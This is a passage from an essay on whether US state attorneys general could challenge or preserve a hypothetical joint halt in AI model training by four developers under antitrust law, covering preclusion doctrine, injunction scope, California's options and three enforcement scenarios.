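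A sympathetic attorney general might even sue the developers in order to protect them. The state could seek its residents' federal damages under the 1976 statute and settle for a small payment, which would bind every resident who hadn't opted out. But the judge would have to approve the settlement, and the lawyers for the *Buist* subscribers would call it a giveaway. Residents of other states could also still sue for damages.

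### One suing state against many supporters

These methods are weak because a state that supports the halt can usually give up only its own claims. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), a man sued for records about an antique aircraft and lost, and his friend then sued for the same records. The Supreme Court held that a judgment doesn't normally bind someone who wasn't a party to the case. Likewise, if the developers defeated Texas, Florida could bring its own case, and a settlement with New York wouldn't prevent either suit.

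The developers may not get such a second chance. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal regulators had already proved that a company misled its shareholders. The Supreme Court held that the shareholders could rely on that finding in their own suit, so the company couldn't dispute it again. If Texas proved that the four developers had made an agreement, other states could try to use that finding the same way. A judge can refuse to allow this when it would be unfair, for example when a state could easily have joined the first case but waited to see who won. State statutes may also define a violation differently, but a finding that the companies signed a promise would be useful under nearly all of them.

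An injunction in one case could end the agreement for everyone. The developers would object that Texas should get relief only for Texas. They would cite *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told federal judges not to give broader relief than the plaintiffs need. But the Court also said that an order can help other people if there is no other way to help the plaintiff. It gave the example of an order to turn down a neighbour's loud music, which benefits the whole street. An order cancelling the training ban would likewise help customers everywhere.

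Texas could get an injunction forbidding the agreement, but no court would require the developers to keep it just because other attorneys general approved of it. The developers could obey the Texas order without breaking any California law. California would have something to enforce, however, if it had made its own contract with the developers, as it did with the truck makers, or had passed a law requiring each of them to halt.

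A single state has more power to end a halt than many states have to preserve it, because the agreement would have to survive every suit against it. But the state might not succeed in time. If the judge refused a preliminary injunction, or an appeals court suspended one, a six-month halt could run its full length.

### California's difficult choice

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed the September letter and enforces the Cartwright Act. On 30 September 2026, his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The same day, he told a business conference that he was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Newsom signed the COMPETE Act.

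At the conference, Bonta called the companies "a top priority for our office". TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that he believes state enforcement and action by Congress can provide more safeguards. His record puts him closest to those who want laws to slow AI down. He is unlikely to go to court to defend a private pact.

If he sued, he would be asking a judge to end a halt in the development of a technology that he has told Congress is dangerous. He could explain that competition law and safety law serve different purposes, but that would be difficult in the week after an AI accident.

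If the attorney general did nothing, subscribers and district attorneys could still sue, and it isn't clear that his supervisory power over district attorneys would let him stop a civil antitrust case. Inaction would also be awkward because he supported higher antitrust penalties as a deterrent, and other competitors with a good cause would expect the same treatment.

An attorney general has more choice over which remedy to seek than over whether the law applies. He could seek a civil penalty without a preliminary injunction, which would punish the participants but probably let the six-month halt run to its end. A cautious judge might wonder why the state hadn't tried to stop the agreement sooner if it was really harmful.

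Bonta's most natural course would be to replace the agreement with separate obligations to the state. California has already done something like this with OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee could stop it from releasing a model. If each developer made a similar promise, with its own tests and conditions for resuming, California could get slower and safer releases without approving a pact between rivals. California would have to avoid arranging identical terms, because another state could treat them as the old agreement in a new form.

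### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, a large coalition sues. The four developers have quietly signed an agreement to halt development, and an employee reports it to a state. James has already urged AI workers to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal. The companies' messages contain a few warnings about safety and many remarks about saving money. Attorneys general who want AI to slow down can join this suit as easily as those who don't, because the documents make the halt look like an ordinary cartel.

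Secrecy, evidence of a profit motive and attempts to hold back outside competitors would make this scenario more likely. So would progress on a federal AI law, because a private pact would then look like a way to avoid public rules. The coalition might still divide over the remedy. New York and California might want to let the developers keep sharing safety findings, while other states might want to forbid nearly all contact between them.

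The second scenario starts with a serious accident. The developers stop openly, publish their reasons and promise to resume once each model passes a set of tests. One state sues anyway, perhaps because its attorney general shares the president's hostility to slowing down or because data centres matter to the local economy. A dozen other attorneys general file a brief opposing a preliminary injunction.

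EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that conservative legal leaders were turning towards Florida after Republicans lost Texas, so an antitrust suit over a joint halt might well come from there. Florida has already sued OpenAI over children's safety, though its attorney general has no known position on such a halt. The suing state would probably have the better legal argument at trial, but the developers would have a good chance of avoiding an early injunction, especially if they had recent evidence of danger and had kept the halt short.

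In the third scenario, the dispute ends before trial. California and New York open an investigation within days of the announcement and demand the agreement and the messages that led to it. The developers want to avoid years of claims for treble damages, and one of them already regrets signing. They cancel the agreement and make separate commitments to the states on testing, outside evaluators and incident reporting.

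This would be more likely if the investigating states had AI safety laws to build on. According to Connecticut Daily Intel, New York has one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A planned share sale by one of the developers would also encourage a quick deal. Texas, Florida or any other state could still sue over the weeks when the original agreement was in force.
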